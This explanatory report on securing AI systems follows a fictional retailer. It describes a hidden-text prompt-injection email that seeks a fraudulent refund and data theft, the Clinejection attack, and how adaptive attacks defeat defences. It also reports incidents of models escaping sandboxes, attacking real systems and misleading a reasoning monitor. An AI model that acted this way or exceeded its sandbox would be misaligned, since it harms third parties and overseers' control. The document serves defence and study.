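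Requirement 3.1.3 of AISVS can catch a replaced model. Kestle has to verify a model's signatures and hashes at deployment and each time the model loads, and reject any that fail. A tester changes one byte of a copy and tries to deploy it, then makes the same change to a model already on the server and restarts it. The restart matters because a check made only at deployment would miss a file altered later.

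### Bills of materials and background checks

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts of a system, such as the base model, the datasets and the software libraries. Requirement 3.1.1 calls for an inventory that covers all deployed models and can produce a bill of materials. Ngo, who works at Microsoft, says these lists are most often used for risk management and incident response. If researchers found a backdoor in the free model, the list would show which of Kestle's systems used it. A software inventory would help in the same way after an attack like the one on LiteLLM. But a bill of materials is only as complete as the information its writers had, and the publisher may not know every source of its own data.

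Kestle can partly make up for missing information by checking the publisher. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends looking at the publisher's earlier models and activity, finding out which base model the new one derives from, and checking whether the publisher discloses the training data. It treats a missing or vague model card, the document that describes a model, as a warning sign. It also recommends recording the exact version, because updates can change a model.

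These checks favour well-known publishers, which seems reasonable for a company of Kestle's size. But a careful attacker can build a respectable history, and a reputable publisher can unknowingly train on poisoned pages.

### Changes to a model

A model can also become unsafe after Kestle has approved it. An intruder or a dishonest employee might replace it, or an honest engineer might damage it by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training (cited in Souly and colleagues). Testing the free model only before fine-tuning is therefore not enough.

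Change control uses a registry that lists approved model versions and their hashes. The engineer submits a new version, a program runs a fixed set of tests on it, and a second person approves it if the results reach the agreed threshold. The live server accepts only versions on the list. Kestle then gives the new model a small share of the complaints and compares its results with the old model's before moving the rest to the new one.

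AISVS has a requirement for most of these steps. Under 3.2.3, models must pass safety evaluations with defined thresholds before deployment. To check this, a tester submits a version designed to fail and sees whether it can still reach the live server. AISVS also requires new tests after an engineer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run (3.2.7), since compression changes the weights. Under 3.6.1, someone other than the person who requested a fine-tuning run must authorise it. This requirement is in the strictest of the three levels, and a team with one engineer will find it hard to meet.

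Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one goes wrong. Under 3.3.2, Kestle has to restore the weights, the settings and the supporting models in a single step. If a new model came with a new filter that removes personal details from its answers, restoring the old model but keeping the new filter would leave Kestle running a combination nobody had tested. To check the requirement, a tester triggers a rollback and compares the hash of every part with the registry.

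None of this reliably finds a backdoor. In the October 2026 experiment, the poisoned models behaved almost perfectly without the trigger, so they would probably pass a test set that does not contain it. Rollback doesn't help if the original download was poisoned, because the older version is poisoned too.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for it, remove its safety training by fine-tuning it further, and study it for weaknesses without anyone noticing. Developers of valuable models have the most to lose. Kestle's free model is already public, but Kestle should protect the version fine-tuned on customers' emails much as it protects the emails, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

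RAND, a research organisation, recommends encrypting the model's weights and restricting access by role and privilege. Encryption makes a stolen disk or backup useless to anyone without the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to copy them from its memory. Narrow access therefore matters as much as encryption. Website staff don't need the key, and engineers can usually work on the model without being able to download it.

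Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a model because its weights are a large file. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the text of a million ordinary answers might come to 4 gigabytes. If the provider capped outgoing data from its servers at 5 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 28 days to take the whole file, even if the theft used the entire allowance. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need a week. The limit gives the provider time to notice the theft, but only if every route out of the building has one, including backups and employees' laptops.

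Hardware isolation protects the weights while the model runs. Some processors can encrypt a program's memory so that other software on the machine cannot read it, and can produce a signed report identifying the running program. The provider's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the report matches an approved program. An administrator with full control of the machine would still not get the weights. Isolation does not protect against a mistake in the approved program, and researchers have bypassed the protections in several generations of this hardware, often with physical access to it.

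In the AISVS chapter on model changes, requirement 3.4.3 is the most relevant to theft. It requires the organisation to isolate training and fine-tuning environments from the live service. A tester logged in to a live server should not be able to reach the training system, which often holds unencrypted copies of the weights. The weights on the live server still need the other protections.

### Copying a model through its answers

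A competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers without access to its weights. The copy is usually approximate and strongest on the subjects the competitor asked about. Encryption does not prevent this, because the service is working as designed and the competitor may be a paying customer. RAND's table lists model extraction among the threats that encrypting weights addresses, which is misleading if readers take "extraction" to mean copying through answers.

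Rate limits, which cap how many questions an account can ask in a given period, make this copying slower and more expensive. If a copier needs a million answers and the provider allows each account 1,000 a day, one account would take almost three years, but 200 accounts would take five days. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts and whether the provider notices 200 new customers asking similar questions. Rate limits also restrict honest customers with heavy workloads, so the provider will get requests for higher limits, and copiers can make the same request.

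A provider can also reveal less in each answer. HITRUST's AI security topics include limits on the specificity and precision of outputs. If Kestle offered its complaint sorter to other shops, it could return only "urgent" or "routine" and leave out the probability, which would help someone trying to copy the model. This does little to protect a language model, because customers pay for the full text. For a daily limit of 1,000 questions per account, a testable requirement would be that the service refuses the 1,001st, even if the account uses a second access key.

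### What Kestle needs if it only rents

If Kestle drops the complaint sorter and keeps only the rented assistant, it can leave most of these controls to the provider. It still has to protect its own software and documents, and it needs evidence that the provider has the other controls in place.

| Risk | What Kestle does | What Kestle asks its provider for |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Controls who can change the documents that the assistant searches | Sources of training data, how the provider screens them, and results of backdoor tests |
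| Malicious software | Keeps a bill of materials for its own search software and verifies its downloads | How the provider checks outside models and code |
| Unannounced model change | Fixes the model version, logs it and repeats its tests after a change | Notice of changes, and a date until which the old version stays available |
| Stolen weights | Protects its own access keys | Audit evidence on encryption, access and outgoing data |
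| Copying through answers | Sets a spending limit on its account | Whether the rate limits leave room for Kestle's normal use |

Kestle trains no models, but its documents still need protection. OWASP's *Development-time threats* notes that text a system retrieves and adds to a prompt needs protecting just as training data does. Someone who can edit Kestle's returns policy can change the assistant's answers without touching the model.

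Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, an auditor asks whether the provider has controls for data handling, model access and the integrity of updates, and looks at reports such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. Kestle can ask the same questions and request a summary of what the auditor tested. The provider will also depend on other suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes that AI vendors often source or manage data, models, software, hardware and outside services, each with its own weaknesses, so Kestle should ask which of these the provider has reviewed.

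Changes by the provider need the most attention. When a provider changes the model, the version or the routing of requests, requirement 3.5.2 calls for a new security evaluation before the customer continues to use the model in high-risk work, which would include paying refunds. Under 3.5.3, Kestle's logs must record the exact model identifier that the provider returns, or state that it returned none. A tester can check ten log entries for this. The FINOS controls go further and require users to pin an unchangeable version and approve any new one before use.

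Kestle still has to trust the provider about which model produced an answer, because the model identifier is only text in the reply. Sharif states in a proposal for an internet standard that no production system signs individual outputs to tie them to a model version and its training data. Kestle can send the assistant the same 100 questions every night, including some injected refund instructions, and investigate if the results shift. This would detect a large change in behaviour but probably not a backdoor.

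A large provider may not answer a detailed questionnaire from a company of 300 people. Kestle could look for another provider, or keep the one it has and treat the model as untrusted. In that case, the refund tool has to reject improper payments whatever the model outputs.

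## Which controls protect a running AI system and its agents?

Suppose a customer emails Kestle about a cracked casserole dish that cost £38. The email also contains instructions for any AI system that reads it, written in white text on a white background below the photographs. The instructions are to refund £190 to the sender's card and send the ten latest complaints to an outside address. The next morning, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the new complaints and prepare any refunds.

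### Before the model answers

Kestle screens each email when it arrives. A program compares the text a person would see with the text in the file, which exposes the white paragraph, and a classifier scores the rest for signs of an injected instruction. Kestle can keep a doubtful email out of the assistant's search while staff still read it in their inbox, so a false alarm takes up a few minutes of their time. Screening removes careless attacks but is less useful against careful ones, such as the EchoLeak email, which got past Microsoft's classifier.

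The employee's request then starts a search. Kestle's software should check whether the employee may read each document the search finds, and drop any they may not, before any passage reaches the model. This is safer than letting the search read everything and instructing the model to keep salaries confidential, because an injected paragraph might override that instruction but cannot extract a payroll file that the model never received.

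The agent chapter of AISVS, as of April 2026, requires application code, not the model, to enforce access rules. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), a blog post, lists this among its "non-negotiables", along with sandboxed tools, execution budgets and human approval for high-impact actions. The access check does not block the casserole email, because the employee is allowed to read complaints.

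Kestle also has to separate its own instructions from the customer's words, because the model receives both as one text. A simple way is to put each retrieved passage between markers and tell the model to treat it as information. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do so.

A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the email, has no tools, and may return only a few fixed fields, such as the order number and whether the customer wants a refund. The second has the tools and never sees the email. The hidden paragraph can at most put a wrong value in a field, and ordinary software can reject an order number that doesn't exist.

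### When the model follows the email

Suppose Kestle uses only the markers, and the model tries to follow the instructions in the paragraph. For this task the assistant can read complaints, look up orders and request refunds. It cannot forward the ten complaints because it has no function for sending mail to outside addresses. The refund tool pays only against an existing order, only to the card that paid for it, and never more than the price, so it rejects a £190 refund for a £38 dish. A rule requiring a second person's approval only for payments over £200 would have let the refund through.

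The tool could still pay £38 to someone who broke the dish on purpose, which is one reason to have a person confirm refunds. Even at its lowest level, AISVS requires explicit human approval for actions such as financial transfers. The employee should see the order, price and amount from the order database, because a summary by the model may contain the attacker's argument. OWASP (2025) reports that confident, polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions.

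Staff who confirm 80 refunds a day will soon click without reading. Kestle might pay the smallest refunds automatically so that staff check the rest properly. That would breach the AISVS requirement, and Kestle's managers would have to record why they accept the risk.

Next, a program checks the output and removes images and links that point outside the company before the browser displays the answer. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past checks of this kind, so Kestle might prefer to display answers as plain text, though they would look worse.

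The server that runs the assistant should be able to connect only to a short list of addresses, such as the model provider and the order database. If an attacker gets the software to send data to any other address, the connection fails. The list must be chosen carefully, as the use of Bing in SearchLeak showed.

Kestle should log refusals as well as successes. The refused payment of £190 may be the most useful entry in that morning's log, because it shows that a hostile email got through the screening and that the model obeyed it.

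### Recognising an attack or limiting its effect

Screening and markers work only if a model judges the text correctly, while the price limit in the refund tool works whatever the model outputs. Kestle can therefore specify the price limit more firmly, and an auditor can conclude more from testing it.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) collects results for controls that depend on recognizing unsafe behavior. The guardrail ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of violations on its own benchmark, and another guardrail, ToolSafe, reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. In a test of 16 agents without added guardrails, none scored above 60% for safety, though newer models may do better.

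Even if Kestle's email filter caught 90.1% of attacks, an attacker who sent 20 different emails, each with an independent chance of being caught, would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.901²⁰) of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

The price limit has no such rate. An engineer can read the code, try £38.00 and £38.01 on a £38 order, and expect the same results tomorrow. Changing the model doesn't affect the results, because the model plays no part in the check. A requirement for the filter has to be a percentage on some set of test emails, so the figure depends on who wrote them, and Kestle has to repeat the test after each update.

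| Control | A requirement Kestle can test | If the model obeys the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Email screening | The filter flags 95 of 100 stored attack emails | It has already failed |
| Markers around passages | Fewer than 1 in 100 test injections lead to a tool call | They have already failed |
| Document access check | A warehouse account receives no passage from the payroll folder | It still holds |
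| Refund rule | The tool refuses £38.01 on a £38 order | It still holds |
| Human approval | The tool pays nothing without approval from a signed-in person | It holds if the person reads the request |
| Output check | The answer page loads no outside images | It holds for the cases the code covers |
| Network limit | The server cannot connect to an unlisted address | It still holds |

Some requirements cannot be written as rules in code. Koch and Wellbrock offer four questions for sorting requirements: whether the software can observe the event before or as it happens, whether the rule is clear enough for a program to decide, whether there is time to step in without defeating the task, and whether someone can reconstruct the evidence later if enforcement is imperfect.

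The rule "No refund above the price paid" passes the first three questions, so software can block a violation. "Staff read the complaint before approving" is hard to enforce at the moment of approval, but Kestle can check afterwards whether anyone approved forty refunds in two minutes. "Replies to customers are fair" fails the second question, so people have to judge it. Koch and Wellbrock add that forcing an unclear rule into software can make an agent less useful without making it much more trustworthy.

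Firm limits do not prevent an assistant from misusing the actions they permit. The casserole email could make the assistant falsely report that a manager had promised the customer a refund. No permission rule prevents a false sentence in a summary, so the filters are still worth having.

### What strict designs cost

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich measured the trade-offs of one strict design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, a model that never sees untrusted text turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from emails and documents. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

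In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for a system with no defence.

The figure comes from simulated tasks and 2025 models, so it is a rough guide. Somebody also has to write the policies, and the guarantee covers actions and data movement, not whether a summary is true. A request such as "Deal with this morning's complaints" is also hard to plan without reading the complaints, because the right actions depend on what they say. Under such a design, Kestle would probably offer staff a few fixed operations, such as "refund this order", and staff would lose some of the freedom that made the assistant attractive.

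According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said that monitoring its models takes about 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI has also said that raising the security of its research environments brought "great cost and delays".

### Document search and memory

Kestle's search software splits each document into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A vector database stores the embeddings and returns the passages closest in meaning to a question. The database is in effect a second copy of the company's documents, and the permissions on the originals do not automatically apply to it. If Kestle moves a salary file to a locked folder in June, passages stored in May may still appear in answers.

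TechTarget's *CISO's guide to vector database security* recommends protecting the data that enters the database, the database itself, and every application and identity that can retrieve from it. SC Media warns that data can leak when several users or applications share one database. Kestle should store each passage with its source and the list of people who may read it, and update both when the original changes. To test this, an engineer removes a colleague's access to one file and then, from that colleague's account, asks a question that can be answered only from that file. The engineer then deletes the file and searches for a sentence from it.

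Memory is a newer problem. An assistant may keep notes between conversations, such as "this customer prefers email to phone". If the casserole email could get the assistant to save a note saying that refunds for this customer need no approval, the attack could succeed three weeks later in a conversation that contains nothing hostile. OWASP's list of agent risks includes memory poisoning for this reason and reports that poisoned memory changed agents' behaviour long after the first contact.

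Kestle can limit this by letting only employees save notes, never the content of a retrieved document. Each note should record its source and date so that an investigator can delete every note that came from one email. Notes should also expire after, say, 30 days. The refund tool should ignore notes and check the order database for approvals.

### Which agent, acting for whom

An agent needs its own account. If the assistant logs in with a shared administrator account, Kestle can't tell its actions from anybody else's, and an attacker who controls the assistant gets all of the administrator's access. If it uses the employee's login, it gains permissions unrelated to the task.

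It is better for each request to identify both the agent and the employee it acts for, and for the tool to allow only what both are permitted to do. For example, an employee may be allowed to change prices, but the refund assistant doesn't need that permission and doesn't have it, so no request made through the assistant can change them.

Tools should check the user's permissions on every request. Suppose an employee leaves the company at noon while the assistant is still working through 200 complaints on her behalf. If the software checked her permissions only when the job began, the assistant would go on making refunds in her name all afternoon. A check on each request would stop it at the next refund.

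Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which governs what data a system may reach, from action control, which applies at the moment of action and governs what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Many companies have spent years on access control but have little action control, because until recently their software did not choose its own actions.

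### Tools that arrive through MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called an MCP server offers a set of tools and describes each one in text. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to call, so they are another route for injection. A malicious server could describe a harmless-looking tool in a way that leads the model to pass it confidential data. An honest server could become malicious after an update.

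OWASP's beta list of ten MCP risks, as summarised in LatticeFlow's *OWASP / MCP Top 10*, includes this kind of tool poisoning, badly managed tokens, permissions that grow over time, and "shadow" deployments. A shadow deployment at Kestle might be a server that a well-meaning analyst set up on a laptop to connect the assistant to a spreadsheet. OWASP calls the list a living document, so it will probably change.

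The MCP chapter of AISVS requires organisations to take servers only from trusted sources, verify them by signature or checksum, and keep a list of permitted servers. It also requires authentication by OAuth 2.1, a standard way of issuing limited tokens, and a check that messages have the expected format. Kestle could go further by storing a hash of every tool description and, if a description changes, blocking the tool until someone has read the new text.

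### Cline's issue-sorting agent

*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a failure that involved most of these controls. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. In December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub, the site where developers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing a report. The report's title went straight into the agent's instructions, and the agent had permission to run commands.

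Khan, a security researcher, found that a title containing an injected instruction could make the agent run an attacker's code. The agent followed the instruction every time he tried this on a copy of the project. The agent's access was fairly narrow, but its job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker could leave altered files there, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal its publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish the version that ordinary users install.

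Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive answer. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. On 10 February someone wrote to him anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials. Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials, but it had deleted the wrong token. On 17 February somebody used the one that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. That version remained the latest release for about eight hours and installed the AI agent OpenClaw on users' machines.

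The harm appears to have been small. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). Nobody has established who published the release. Khan, who had found the flaw, presumes that the publisher exploited it. He saw signs of tampering in the nightly job from the end of January.

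Khan recommends removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, since sorting bug reports requires neither. A better injection filter would have been a poor remedy. He also recommends keeping shared caches out of jobs that hold publishing credentials and using separate credentials for nightly versions. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the nightly credentials could be used to bypass it.

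The failed replacement suggests that after revoking a credential, someone should try to use it and confirm that the service refuses it. This one-minute check would have exposed the mistake on 9 February. Khan also notes that Cline advertised SOC 2 compliance while its security inbox went unanswered for more than a month.

### Isolation that nobody checked

A sandbox limits a program to the files, tools and connections that its operator has provided. It is a firm control if the operator builds it correctly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which the sandbox had a flaw.

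The company was testing Claude models on hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models gained access to real systems. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems installed it.

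Anthropic faulted the models for ignoring evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing the task recklessly. It also believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. An instruction in a prompt does not cut a connection, so Kestle would make the same mistake if it wrote "never contact customers" in the assistant's instructions but left the mail tool connected. A simple safeguard for any sandbox is a program that tries to reach an outside address before each run and cancels the run if the attempt succeeds.

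Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught such behaviour reliably. The classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents. Monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that relies on a model's own account can repeat the model's mistake. Blocking network connections avoids this problem because the block doesn't depend on that account.

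### Limits on loops and spending

Agents can do damage without an attacker. Suppose Kestle's assistant answers a customer's email, receives the customer's automatic holiday reply, and answers that too. Over a weekend, the two programs could exchange thousands of messages, and Kestle would pay its model provider for every one.

The AISVS agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires limits on repetition, parallel work and cost, with a safe halt if an agent runs out of control. Kestle could allow 20 steps per task and a fixed sum per day for model use. A circuit breaker would suit the refund tool. It switches a function off when a total passes a threshold and keeps it off until a person resets it. If 100 fraudulent emails in one day each got a £38 refund, Kestle would lose £3,800. A limit of £1,000 a day on unattended refunds would reduce the loss to £988,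 because the tool would pay the first 26 and refuse the rest.

Anomaly detection is meant to find odd behaviour that is too small to exceed fixed limits. Kestle can record how many refunds the assistant usually requests in an hour, which tools it uses and in what order, and alert someone when the pattern changes. A flash sale will also change the pattern, so the person who gets the alert needs to know the business.

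OpenAI runs its own models, so it can monitor them more deeply than Kestle, which rents its model and has to work from requests, answers and tool calls. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the whole record and decide whether a person needs to act.

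### Stopping an agent

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI built its current monitoring after this incident. When it replayed the records of the incident through the new monitors, they raised an alarm at a point about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

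An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. In September, another model in training used a misconfigured setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the live internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

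OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face incident, from which it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI trains its frontier models with no live internet access, surrounds their sandboxes with virtual machines and a network perimeter, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

The stop mechanism is a separate system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the method:

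1. Each research job obtains an identification number from the central service.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software asks the central service whether the job may continue.
4. A stop order marks the job as terminated, and the model produces nothing more for it.

There is a delay because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. Stopping a research job doesn't depend on the job's own code, which matters because researchers change that code constantly and could easily break a stop function inside it. If the central service fails, the software refuses every request, which engineers call failing closed.

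The 35 seconds begin when the order to stop arrives. Control Room does not decide when to give that order, and in September people took hours to do so. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may keep running after the model stops, and that OpenAI has not published independent test results or how often it has used the system.

Kestle can build a smaller version in the refund tool. Before each payment, the tool checks a switch that any customer service supervisor can turn off, and it makes no payment if the switch is off or unreadable. Kestle should give supervisors written permission to use the switch without asking first, since two and a half hours of hesitation during an incident would be expensive. A fault in the switch also stops legitimate refunds. If that happens on the Saturday before Christmas, staff will have to issue refunds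 by hand, so they should practise before December.

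## How can anyone tell that a control works?

Before Kestle's refund tool pays, an authorisation check verifies that the request carries a valid token for a signed-in employee, and that both the employee and the assistant are allowed to issue refunds. Kestle could support its belief that this check works with five kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are a written policy, an inspected configuration, a functional test, an attack by skilled testers who adapt to the defence, and continuous measurement while the check is in use.

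### One check, five grades of evidence

Kestle's policy might read "Only authorised staff may issue refunds". This proves that management has made a decision and gives staff a rule to follow. But Kestle could write the same sentence before anyone had built the check, so the policy doesn't show whether the check exists.

To inspect the configuration, an engineer opens the live settings, sees that token verification is on, and reads the list of employees with refund permission. This is evidence about the real system, at least for that day. But the setting may not cover every route to the tool. An old internal address might still accept requests without any check, and the settings page would not show it.

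In a functional test, the engineer sends requests and watches what happens. Five requests would be a reasonable start: one each with no token, an expired token, a forged token, a warehouse worker's token, and the token of an employee who may issue refunds. The tool should refuse the first four and pay the fifth. The fifth is needed because a broken tool that refuses everything would pass the other four tests. The engineer will find the old internal address only if they think to try it.

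Skilled testers look for cases the engineer didn't think of, and change their approach each time the system refuses a request. Suppose Kestle gives two of them a week with a copy of the system and its design documents. They discover that the tool checks authorisation when someone creates a refund, but not when someone changes its amount. Someone could therefore raise an approved £5 refund on a £190 order to £190. The testers' report still covers only what two people could find in one week, in one version of the software.

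In continuous measurement, one program sends the five test requests to the live tool every night, using a dummy order, and another matches each payment in the ledger to an authorised request. If the testers had missed the flaw in edited refunds, the ledger comparison would expose the first £190 payment that nobody approved, but only after the money had gone. It would not expose a refund that an employee approved because an email deceived her. A month in which neither program finds a problem is also hard to interpret, because there may have been no attacks. Live measurement is strong evidence only when skilled testers have also attacked the system.

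Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 mostly see policies, settings and the records of other people's tests.

### Why AI controls are harder to test

The authorisation check is ordinary code, so it refuses an expired token every time. It is harder to find out whether a customer's email can make the assistant use a valid token to request a refund nobody asked for.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack email might fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that a success rate measured in one test session may not be reproducible, and suggests averaging several runs. It also warns that test attacks have to suit the application, so Kestle should test its assistant with complaints and orders, not with a general collection of hostile questions.

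Attackers can also put the same instruction in an email in any number of wordings, languages and layouts, so engineers can't test every version the way they can test a token that is missing, expired, forged or somebody else's.

A model update can then undo a good result even if nobody at Kestle has changed anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of injected instructions. But the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A customer who read only the first result might expect the update to be safer in every respect.

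Test results may not carry over from one use of a model to another either. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack got through 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. If Kestle's provider supplies a test result, Kestle needs to know how the model was used in the test.

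### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get the assistant to make an unwanted refund request, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 failures less than 5% of the time, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

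When a test has no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same limit. Kestle would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes to lower the limit to 0.1%. A single success among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

A 1% success rate is still high if an attacker can easily try many times. Anyone can send Kestle 100 emails, and if each has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% per email, it is about 10%.

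Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are only a guide. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, gives 38% and 99%. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so that an attacker who had failed 50 times was usually facing a hard one. A supplier should report success after one, ten and 100 attempts, because nobody can reliably work out the later figures from the first.

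### Why fixed test sets mislead

The calculation for 300 failures assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the system will face. A stored set of 300 test emails often meets neither condition.

Suppose someone at Kestle wrote the set from ten ideas, with 30 wordings of each. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, Kestle has in effect made only ten attempts, and the limit is 26%, not 1%. Kestle's engineers might also adjust the email filter until it catches all 300. Another clean result would then show only that the filter had been adjusted to that set. Attackers keep changing their attempts, dropping whatever fails and developing whatever nearly works.

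*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a large test that shows both the value and the limits of a clean result. FAR.AI, a non-profit, looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as inputs that get a model to break its own safety rules on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tried them on four models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them all.

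The 1,000 random attacks are close to independent draws, so the formula puts their success rate on those two models below about 0.3%. But that limit applies only to random combinations of known techniques, and a skilled attacker can do far better. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while half as many expert-guided attacks produced 385. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

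### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection to measure how far fixed test sets can mislead. Several of the researchers were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but those evaluations usually used fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones.

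For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat it. The attacker had plenty of computing power and could see how the system responded, revise the attack and try again. Three of the methods were automated, and the fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

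| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 2% | 96% |

Spotlighting closely resembles the markers that Kestle puts around retrieved passages, so this result is directly relevant to Kestle's assistant. Classifiers did little better, with attacks getting past three of the four more than 90% of the time and the most resistant one 71% of the time. However, the attacker could see the classifier's confidence score, which Kestle's customers never would. Keeping the design secret helped another defence, MELON, only a little. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design and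 95% of the time when the attacker did.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to text, so the results are weak evidence about rules enforced in code, such as Kestle's price limit.

Tests in 2026 have mostly confirmed that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gap was sometimes smaller than in earlier tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured how often the strongest attack on each defence succeeded. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another it rose by 11.5 percentage points. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks automatically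 and regained substantial success against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones. The exceptions included CaMeL, the strict design that tracks where each value came from. New wording cannot get past such a design as long as its policies are correct, so testers should spend their time on the policies.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract embedded secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can find a known secret more easily than it can recognise any confidential sentence, so Kestle should not expect a general filter to do as well.

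### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading AI developers by trying to break them. The UK government reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an institute researcher, gives a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The testers still broke every system, but attack time is a useful measure of control strength because it shows progress that a yes-or-no result misses.

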